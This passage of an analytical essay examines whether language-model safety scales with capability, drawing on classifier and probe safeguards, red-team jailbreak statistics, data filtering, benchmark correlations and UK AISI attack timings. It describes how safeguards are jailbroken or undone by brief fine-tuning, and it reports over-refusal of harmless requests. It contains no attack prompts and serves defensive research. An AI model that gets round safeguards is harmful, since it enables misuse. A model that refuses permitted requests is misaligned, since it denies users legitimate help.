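where h stands for the model's activations at that token, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

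A probe can act on the internal signal of harm that, in Kwon's experiments, models registered but did not act on.

In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then bases its decision on both scores, weighted almost equally. Human red-teamers tested each design by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The table counts an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

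| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Assuming the earlier design still added about 23 percent to the compute needed to run a model, the final system would add less than 1 percent.

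Over-refusal improved less than Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison suggests. They compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but their own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073 percent. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. All of these rates include any harmful requests that the classifiers blocked correctly, so the actual over-refusal rates were lower.

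The evidence that the final system is more secure than the earlier design rests on finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the two were equally secure, that many attempts should have revealed about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12 percent. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier design's rate. However, these calculations wrongly assume that the attempts were independent, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

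The systems also protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much, because the 2025 work found that security depended mainly on the classifiers. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no red-teamer found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the reward program did find such jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

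### Do larger classifiers work better?

A classifier is usually a language model itself, so scale could improve it even if scale barely improves the refusals of the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues compared two of their classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. They set both to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, so neither could do better just by blocking more. The smaller classifier, about a third the size of the larger, let more attacks through.

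Yet the probe, which takes thousands of times less compute to run, beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one. This may be because it reads the activations of a much larger model. If so, probes could improve as the models they protect become more capable, but the researchers did not compare probes across models of different sizes. The probe also flagged more scientific requests that were harmless.

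*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guard models, classifiers that developers can add to their own products. It found that guards can learn a misleading pattern from their training data and miss harmful answers they would otherwise catch. Three families included both a guard with about one billion parameters or fewer and one with eight billion. In each, the smaller guard was generally more vulnerable, though not in every test.

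Training data also mattered. A guard with four billion parameters, trained on more varied safe answers, was less vulnerable than guards with seven and eight billion parameters whose training data contained the misleading pattern. Feng and colleagues also adjusted a few internal components in seven guards, without retraining or enlarging them, and reduced one form of the failure by about 79 percent.

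Scale therefore seems to help classifiers more reliably than it helps models without safety training. This makes sense because a guard model has been trained for the job, and larger models tend to learn more from such training. To get this benefit, a developer who builds a larger assistant also has to pay for a larger classifier and run it on the traffic.

### One model, two products

Anthropic builds Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same underlying model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, an independent writer who reviewed their system card, describes the more permissive safeguards in Mythos as the only difference between them. Because the two products share a model, scale cannot explain any difference in what they refuse.

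Mythos 5.2 is capable enough for the safeguards to matter. Mowshowitz quotes an account of an exercise in which 16 people used the model to work on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic nevertheless judged that it had not reached the company's second biological risk threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace rare experts.

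The system card for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows how greater capability can lead to more over-refusal. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless and borderline requests because the model's greater hacking ability called for a wider safety margin. The classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to block a request than those of Claude Opus 5, which is much weaker on most of the card's cybersecurity tests.

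The scale hypothesis predicts the opposite, and the underlying model may well understand those requests better. But Anthropic judged that letting harmful requests through had become more dangerous, and it set the threshold accordingly. It can also loosen safeguards without replacing the model. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives substantially.

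Safeguards can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. The developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, writes that an outside benchmarking company found Fable 5 handing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

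Classifiers don't change the model's capability, but they can make the product less capable. This is a kind of safety tax, although it doesn't come from retraining, and a company can exempt approved users from it.

Rerouting also complicates refusal scores. If the weaker model answers a harmful request, a test may count this as compliance by the stronger one. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker fallback model. Those were real failures, but the attacker got only the weaker model's help. A fair comparison would have to record which model answered and how dangerous the answer was.

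### Waiting for the filters to catch up

Safeguards have already determined when Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that the company at first considered existing safeguards insufficient and gave access to only a few organizations. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. Fable 5 was more capable than anything the company had previously released, so reduced capability was not what made it safe to release.

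On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would again hold back, pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The aim, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

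Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a separate decision that concerns alignment and security more broadly. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

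If protection against misuse automatically kept pace with capability, Anthropic would have little reason to wait. The pause is costly for a company that sells access to its models, so it is more persuasive than a statement of concern. But it is one company's judgment, and the same essay argues for legislation. Ortutay notes that Amodei wants governments to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. In September, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

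The filters may also be improving despite the pause, but not fast enough to give a more capable model the better protection it needs. Suppose a new model makes each successful misuse ten times as harmful, while better filters cut attack success from 5 to 2 percent of attempts. With the same number of attempts, the expected harm would be four times as high. A developer could therefore be right to delay a release even if its scores had improved with every previous one.

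The pause is also weak evidence about refusal of plain harmful requests. Those filters are meant to stop determined attackers and rare but severe kinds of misuse, where even a small failure rate may be too high.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can try to protect a model that anyone can download by preventing it from learning dangerous information in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed.

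The filter had two stages, much like Anthropic's later classifiers. The first used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and the second used a small language model to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data scored close to chance on tests of knowledge related to biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated capabilities.

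The filtered models also substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. Protections added after pretraining had generally failed within a few dozen steps. Guo and colleagues undid most of the refusal in two assistants with only about a hundred ordinary instructions.

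Fine-tuning undoes refusal so easily because the knowledge is still there. The refusing model only needs to stop declining, while the filtered model has to learn the subject. The two kinds of protection fail in different circumstances:

| Situation | Model that has the knowledge but refuses | Model that lacks the knowledge and does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Declines | Tries to help, but probably gets it wrong |
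| Successful jailbreak | Gives a useful answer | Still gets it wrong |
| Brief fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | May start to comply | Still lacks the knowledge |
| User supplies the dangerous information | May decline to work with it | Can use it |

The last situation is the main weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search tool retrieved it. Many current assistants can search the web, so removing the information from their parameters would not be enough.

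Filtering also works better for some harms than others. A developer may be able to identify and remove much of the specialized knowledge needed to build a biological weapon, but writing a threatening message takes almost no specialized knowledge, and a model could hardly learn ordinary language without learning how to do it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one subject at one model size, so their results do not show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

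A test that counts refusals can give badly misleading results for a filtered model, because it records any attempt to answer as a failure, even if the answer is useless.

Data filtering is hard to classify as either a benefit of pretraining or a separate investment in safety. Developers add the filter specifically to make the model safer, but it takes effect in the base model, before any safety training. Someone who finds that one base model gives less dangerous help than another might therefore conclude that the safety came from ordinary pretraining. In this experiment, the filtered and unfiltered models had the same number of parameters, so size could not explain the difference.

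A safety property that appears during pretraining supports the scale hypothesis only if it also grows with the amount of pretraining on data that the developer did not select for safety. Few developers publish enough about their data for outsiders to check this.

A developer can relax classifiers for selected users more easily than it can reverse the filtering of pretraining data. Anthropic can relax the safeguards for an approved biologist by providing Mythos instead of Fable, which uses the same underlying model. If the company had removed the relevant biology from the pretraining data, the biologist would have to supply the missing material, or the company would have to train another model.

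## Correlations between safety scores and capability across many models

Outsiders can rarely retrain a large model, but they can test many finished ones and check whether the more capable models are also safer. These comparisons cover far more models than training experiments do. Their weakness is that the models also differ in who made them, when they were made, and how much safety training they received.

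Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of models on a wide range of safety benchmarks. They found that about half of the benchmarks measure only capability, but that half did not include the tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

### The charge of safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. Suppose a company trains a larger model, sees its score rise on a test labeled "truthfulness", and announces progress on safety. The gain is real, but the company may have done nothing for safety beyond what it would have done anyway.

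This need not be deliberate. The paper suggests three causes:

- Research by safety teams and well-known safety researchers tends to count as safety research by default, whatever it contains.
- Companies want to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching them.
- Researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

These are plausible, but the paper does not measure how common any of them is. Its evidence concerns the benchmarks that make safetywashing possible.

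### From twelve test scores to one correlation

The method starts with a matrix that has one row for each model and one column for each capability test. Ren and colleagues used twelve tests, on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and math. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then reduced each row to a single number. If zᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on test j, then

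capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂.

Principal component analysis chooses the weights w, whose squares must add up to 1, so that the resulting scores vary as much as possible between models. This weighted sum, called the first principal component, captured 70.8 percent of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3 percent among 27 base models, so a single score per model accounts for most of the differences between them on the twelve tests.

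The last step compares this score with a safety score. Ren and colleagues turned every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100 percent if the two rankings match and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

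An invented example with four models and two capability tests shows the whole calculation. Rank 1 is the lowest.

| Invented model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability score | Capability rank | Attacks that fail | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.78 | 1 | 80% | 4 |
| B | 50 | 45 | −0.32 | 2 | 40% | 1 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0.04 | 3 | 60% | 3 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 2.06 | 4 | 50% | 2 |

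With only two tests whose scores rise together, both weights equal 1/√2. Model A's rescaled scores are −1.34 and −1.18, which gives (−1.34 − 1.18)/√2 = −1.78. The rank differences are −3, 1, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 14. The capabilities correlation is therefore 1 − 84/60 = −0.4, or −40 percent. In this example, the more capable models tend to be worse at resisting attacks.

Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with the estimated number of training operations for the 21 of 26 chat models that had estimates. This tests the scale hypothesis more directly, although capability and training operations were nearly interchangeable among base models, with a correlation of 96.5 percent.

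For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. They call anything below 40 percent low.

### Which safety scores follow capability

The table gives the results for chat models that bear most on refusal, along with some that show the contrast.

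| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Graders like the model's answers | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| ETHICS | The model recognizes common moral judgments | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | The model avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Sycophancy | The model does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
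| WMDP, three subjects | The model lacks hazardous knowledge | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | The attack fails | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | The attack fails | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks found by mathematical optimization | The attack fails | −28.4% | −9.2% |

The benchmarks with correlations near 80 percent are the ones open to safetywashing. ETHICS mostly tests knowledge of what people consider wrong, which increases with model size. The same growth in knowledge gives models worse safety scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

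Jailbreak resistance did not improve with capability in this sample. All three correlations are negative, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), states that jailbreak resistance is not strongly correlated with general capability. Going by these results, a company that reported better jailbreak resistance in a larger model could not have gotten it from capability alone.

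The paper's appendix also covers harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, which matter more for the basic refusal rate. For such requests in HarmBench, the correlation with capability was −18.2 percent, ranging from −38.7 percent for misinformation to 7.3 percent for a category of general harm. The correlation was −24.9 percent on a separate cybersecurity test of false refusals, so more capable models were not better at answering harmless requests either.

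In these chat models, capability correlated only weakly with refusal, resistance to attack and over-refusal, and all three correlations were in the opposite direction to that expected under the scale hypothesis.

The word "robustness" can obscure this result because it also covers some older tests that contain no harmful requests. These tests use ordinary language questions altered or selected to make a model answer wrongly. Scores on two of them, ANLI and AdvGLUE, had correlations of 81.5 and 65.5 percent with capability. A developer could therefore raise its "adversarial robustness" by building a more capable model, without improving refusal.

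A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be a good one. It may only measure capability, or it may measure a real safety property that improves with capability. Ren and colleagues accept the second possibility and conclude that if capability will fix a problem, safety researchers should work on something else. They named the companion post after Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", his argument that methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually outperform others. By their reasoning, jailbreaks are a good problem to work on because larger models had not eliminated them.

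### Base models show a stronger trend

More capable base models tended to produce the harmful answer more often. The correlation between their safety scores and capability was −65.5 percent for plain harmful requests and between −61.5 and −79.2 percent for the three kinds of jailbreak.

Some of this correlation probably arises because the smallest models are incompetent. The smallest in the sample has half a billion parameters, and a base model that small may ramble or repeat itself in response to a harmful request, so the attack fails and the model scores as safe. A more capable base model continues the text coherently and supplies the answer.

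Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend in the newer Qwen3.5 base models, but they counted rambling as a failure to refuse, whereas Ren and colleagues counted it as a failed attack.

The correlation was much weaker in chat models than in base models. We would expect this if refusal depended largely on post-training and developers' post-training methods varied at every level of capability. The chat and base samples are not perfectly matched, but most of the models appear in both.

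### How much 26 models can show

A correlation from 26 models is imprecise. An approximate 95 percent interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity whose error is close to normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3).

For the jailbreaks written by people, r = −0.314 and z = −0.325. With n = 26, the standard error is 1/√23 = 0.209, so the 95% confidence interval for z is −0.325 ± 1.96 × 0.209, or −0.734 to 0.084. Converted back to a correlation, the interval is about −63 to +8 percent.

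| HarmBench test | Models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written by people | 26 chat | −31.4% | −63% to +8% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | 26 chat | −42.8% | −70% to −5% |
| Jailbreaks found by optimization | 26 chat | −28.4% | −60% to +12% |
| Plain harmful requests | 26 chat | −18.2% | −53% to +22% |
| Plain harmful requests | 27 base | −65.5% | −83% to −37% |

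Most of the chat results are therefore compatible with both no correlation and a fairly strong negative one, but not with a correlation near the 80 percent that TruthfulQA had. The sample provides good evidence that capability did not reliably prevent jailbreaks in these models, but it doesn't establish that capability makes jailbreaks easier.

The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Ren and colleagues say they tested the same models on every safety benchmark, but they don't give a separate model count for the jailbreak tests, and any missing model would widen the intervals. The formula also treats the models as independent, but the 26 chat models came from only eight developers, and eight of the models belong to one family, Qwen1.5. If the 26 models carried as much information as 13 independent ones, the first interval would run from about −74 to +29 percent.

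### Who made the models, and when

Differences between developers may explain the negative correlations better than differences in capability. The three Mistral models had capability scores of 0.72, 3.35 and 4.85 (the highest in the sample), while the three Llama 2 models scored −1.86, −0.78 and 1.21. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 was strict and Mistral was permissive.

Suppose, as a simplification, that all three Llama 2 models resisted attacks equally well and all three Mistral models equally badly. Capability would then make no difference within either family, but the correlation between capability and resistance across the six models would be −68 percent, because the more permissive developer had the more capable models. The policy hypothesis is true in this example, but a correlation across developers can't distinguish it from an effect of capability.

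Release dates should instead make the correlations more positive, since later models tend to be more capable and to have more safety research behind them. This can't explain the negative correlations for jailbreaks, but it could have hidden a stronger negative relationship. It might also account for some of the high correlations elsewhere.

Ren and colleagues also tested every model with old attacks, reusing HarmBench jailbreaks that other researchers had prepared. Their conclusion lists this under "dynamic adversarial robustness", but the attacks were static because nobody adapted them to the model under test. A static attack can fail because it happens not to suit a model, even if a slightly different one would succeed.

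More capable target models usually resisted attacks better in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, where the attackers did adapt. Both results can be right if the developers of capable models began to invest more in safety. Live red-teaming of deployed models is another way to test the trend.

Every language model in the main analysis was an open model from 2023 or 2024. Ren and colleagues left out closed models for technical reasons, and GPT-4o scored clearly above the open models on their capability scale. The correlations therefore cover a range of capability that current models exceeded long ago.

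### Does the correlation describe the benchmark or the past?

In the comments on the companion post, shash42 objected that the method describes how AI development has gone, not what a benchmark measures. If developers put more safety work into their more capable models, even a good safety benchmark will correlate with capability. If they start removing hazardous knowledge from those models, WMDP's strongly negative correlation could turn positive, even with the same questions. shash42 added that someone could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received more safety work.

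In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show a causal or intrinsic connection, and that they depend on which models and capability tests researchers choose. adamk defended them as a practical first step toward identifying which safety problems will persist as models grow, and said the method makes most sense within one class of similarly trained models, or even one family. The paper does not claim that the correlations will hold for more capable models or new safety techniques.

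This concedes most of the objection. Ren and colleagues had themselves noticed that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and expected sycophancy might change in the same way. Their method can show that developers can't rely on capability to produce a given safety property under current practice, but not that capability would never produce it.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that correlation ignores the size of a change. If safety scores rose only from 90.0 to 90.5 percent across all the models, but in exactly the same order as capability, the correlation would be 100 percent, even though nobody could advertise such a small gain as a breakthrough. adamk agreed that the spread of scores matters, and that a benchmark whose scores barely differ between models is usually less open to safetywashing.

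Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. Random scores would have a correlation near zero. So would scores on a test that almost every model passes, because tiny differences would decide the ranks. The low correlations for jailbreak tests therefore show that those tests don't measure general capability, but not whether they measure refusal well.

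### Why not just use the benchmarks properly?

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful for comparing safety methods on the same model, since capability then hardly varies. Ren and colleagues reject the idea that the field could just agree to use such benchmarks only in this way, because they think people ignore such norms.

One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one part, the question leaves the answer open, and a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. In the other, the text supplies the answer, so answering mostly takes careful reading. The BBQ paper presented this second part as a comparison. Scores on it had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them among the safety results for its Gemma models.

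Another example is the Brier score, which researchers use to test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It works for comparing methods on a single model, but across chat models it had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, because the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A related measure that scores only calibration had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

The argument about incentives is convincing, since a company with a more capable model has a strong incentive to report the tests on which it does well. But a few examples don't show how often norms fail. The companion post also applies the criticism only to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, not to diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached some level of capability. For the benchmarks it does criticize, Ren and colleagues want tests designed to control for capability, and they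 ask the creators of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation between safety scores and capability.

### Newer models, and differences between companies

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined the same question in newer models, using tests of misalignment and jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, the correlation between capability and safety was 0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025. In an expanded panel of 41 models, it was 0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The expanded panel suggests a modest positive relationship, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

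The correlation between capability and misalignment changes sign depending on which models are tested. It was −0.45 for the original 21 models, +0.54 for six newer ones and +0.01 for another 13. For all 40 together, it was −0.16.

Within organizations, the correlations averaged 0.26 for jailbreaks and −0.14 for misalignment, and they varied in sign. Differences between organizations were larger. After adjusting for capability, the study found organization effects of 0.34 for jailbreaks and 0.57 for misalignment, on a scale from 0 (the organization makes no difference) to 1 (it accounts for everything). Models with similar capability scores could therefore differ a great deal in safety depending on who made them, as both the investment and policy hypotheses predict.

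Refusal of plain requests is becoming hard to study by correlating it with capability. On one test, 11 of the 22 models with jailbreak scores refused every such request, so there was no difference among those 11 for capability to explain.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions when working as agents, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a chat ranking based on users' votes. It concludes that safety must be a separate goal in development. The weak correlation supports this, but avoiding dangerous actions as an agent is not quite the same as refusing a user's request.

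### Is refusal a single trait?

All of these correlations assume that a safety score measures one thing. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams, can test that assumption. It treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question, or item. In its common two-parameter form,

P(model passes item) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, models with θ = −1 and θ = 1 pass it 12 and 88 percent of the time. If its discrimination is 0.5, they pass it 38 and 62 percent of the time, so the result is much weaker evidence of either model's trait level.

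*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers collected from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of its senior authors are from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers estimated θ for each model on each benchmark. They then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for factors, shared traits that could explain why some benchmarks rank models alike. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance and three explained 77 percent, so a single "safety" trait does not fit the scores.

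They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) and moderately related to contextual harm (0.65).

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and this is the most informative result for the three hypotheses. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, ranked models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

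The policy hypothesis predicts this if models differ mainly in where their cut-off lies. Al Hasan and Biswas found no such tradeoff, but the larger study is better evidence. Still, a correlation of about −0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so some models could still be much better than others at telling the requests apart.

The third factor is less certain. It is based on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a test about health. These were the only two benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by searching for set phrases, a method that Röttger and colleagues had found unreliable. The two may group together partly because of this shared method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the existence of at least two traits firmly established, and they caution that the factor names are summaries.

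They do not report how these factors correlate with model size or capability. TruthfulQA gives an indirect clue, because it helps define the truthfulness factor and its multiple-choice version had a correlation of 81.2 percent with capability in *Safetywashing*. If the truthfulness factor were that closely correlated with capability, the correlation between refusal strictness and capability would have to lie between about −0.58 and 0.59. But this clue is weak, because the newer study scored written answers, and when those were scored for truthfulness alone in Ren and colleagues' chat models, the correlation with capability was only 32.8 percent.

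The results also give a small hint about size. A short test could tell apart all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of models on at least one benchmark, and 24 of those 41 pairs were different versions or sizes of a model from the same company.

### Several kinds of refusal inside one benchmark

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to 81 models in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. Four of its datasets reward refusing harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92 to 94 percent of the items on average, so only HarmBench, where the average was 67 percent, still separated the models well.

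Even HarmBench measured more than one trait. The researchers predicted unseen results better when they gave each model separate scores for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text than with one overall score. The direct and scenario scores correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at only 0.451 and 0.603 with the copyright score, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorized it. Separate scores for direct and scenario requests still gave better predictions after the researchers removed the copyright items.

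HarmBench's copyright items could create a false link between capability and compliance, as Mazeika and colleagues' results for large models suggest. Ren and colleagues' breakdown of HarmBench does not list a copyright category, so this problem probably does not affect their results.

Stewart and colleagues also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated level of refusal. The two companies' models still differed on 13 of 398 items, but on only one after the researchers matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request. An overall score can make two companies appear to train their models to treat particular requests differently when the models actually differ in how they handle a whole class of requests.

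Models available only through their developers' services averaged 0.776 on HarmBench, compared with 0.507 for models with openly available parameters. The first group probably includes many of the most capable models, but also those whose developers have the most to lose from misuse. Scale, investment and policy could each explain the gap.

### Strict models tend to be strict about everything

If refusal depends on a general cut-off, a model that often refuses one kind of request should often refuse other kinds too. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PowerBench* with 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They asked the models for help with gaining power, reducing someone else's power, or taking power from someone. For comparison, they added requests that shift no power but that a cautious assistant might decline, such as dark fiction or an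 explanation of how a type of scam works.

Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 percent for the most permissive model to 35.2 percent for the strictest. The models ranked similarly across kinds of request, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.88. Martorell and colleagues conclude that refusal rate appears to be a general feature of a model. They did not detect an effect of the developer's country.

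This fits with HarmBench measuring separate traits. Its scores on direct and scenario requests have a correlation of 0.785, so models that are strict about one tend to be strict about the other, but each score still provides some information that the other doesn't. *PowerBench* finds the same pattern in borderline requests, where refusing is often a matter of judgment. A high refusal rate on those requests is not necessarily safer, since the power-related ones involve no harmful or illegal means.

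Martorell and colleagues also measured each model's capability and found one relationship with refusal. Models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and for requests that shift power, this increase was larger in more capable models. The comparison requests did not show this trend, but the trends for the two kinds of request did not differ significantly. More capable models may pay more attention to who is asking, which is different from refusing more overall.

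The models answered with reasoning turned off. In a preliminary check of eight of them, turning reasoning on lowered refusal on average. If refusal simply rose with capability, reasoning should have increased it. But these requests are ambiguous, so a model that reasons for longer may be right to refuse less.

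## Tests of deployed models by red teams and public scoreboards

Most people use a language model through a product that includes the developer's filters, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. Governments, nonprofits and companies now test products under roughly these conditions. Their tests cover the most capable models, which weren't included in the older correlations. But the testers don't control how developers train those models, and often don't know how they were trained.

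### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and has found them in every system it has tested.

Some jailbreaks now take much more work to find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

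In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red-teaming, Davies (2025) calls the time needed to break a system a rough measure of its protection. It depends on luck and on what the expert already knows. Davies also says the team has found more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so a new system that takes as long to break as the last one may be better protected. Timing ends when the model complies, and UK AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that compliance doesn't show whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

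UK AISI links the progress to extra layers of protection, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment, Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. The institute helps developers with this work. Davies mentions finding and fixing attacks with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers. The institute is therefore well placed to know, but it also has some interest in concluding that such work is effective. The later system may have been more capable as well as better protected, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which mattered.

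### Thirty times harder in one category

A comparison within a single model avoids that problem. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

Both times come from the same model, so its size, pretraining data, general capability and release date can't explain the thirtyfold gap between them. The model must have some protection specific to biological requests, probably safeguards that developers built for this purpose, such as classifiers that detect only a few kinds of dangerous content.

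Another possible explanation is that biological misuse is easier to defend against. UK AISI notes that safeguards may not need to block as many legitimate requests in categories with few harmless uses. The same effort might therefore provide more protection in biology than in hacking, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. But the developer still had to make that effort, and its decision to protect biology first also matters.

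The gap is also consistent with greater capability making a model harder to attack in every category, with targeted safeguards adding to that. Any such benefit was probably small, though. If capability alone made models robust, a leading model should last longer than 10 minutes in its less protected categories.

Developers also differ widely. Davies says that when the institute attacked recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. UK AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort and money companies spend on defenses and which systems they choose to protect best. Open models are especially hard to protect because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

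### Capability and resistance to human attackers

When Davies started in this field, some people expected that smarter models would understand their situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. The institute tested this with attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted the attacks.

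More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, with R² = 0.097. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Differences in capability therefore accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. Because the trend was positive, the correlation is

r = √0.097 ≈ 0.31.

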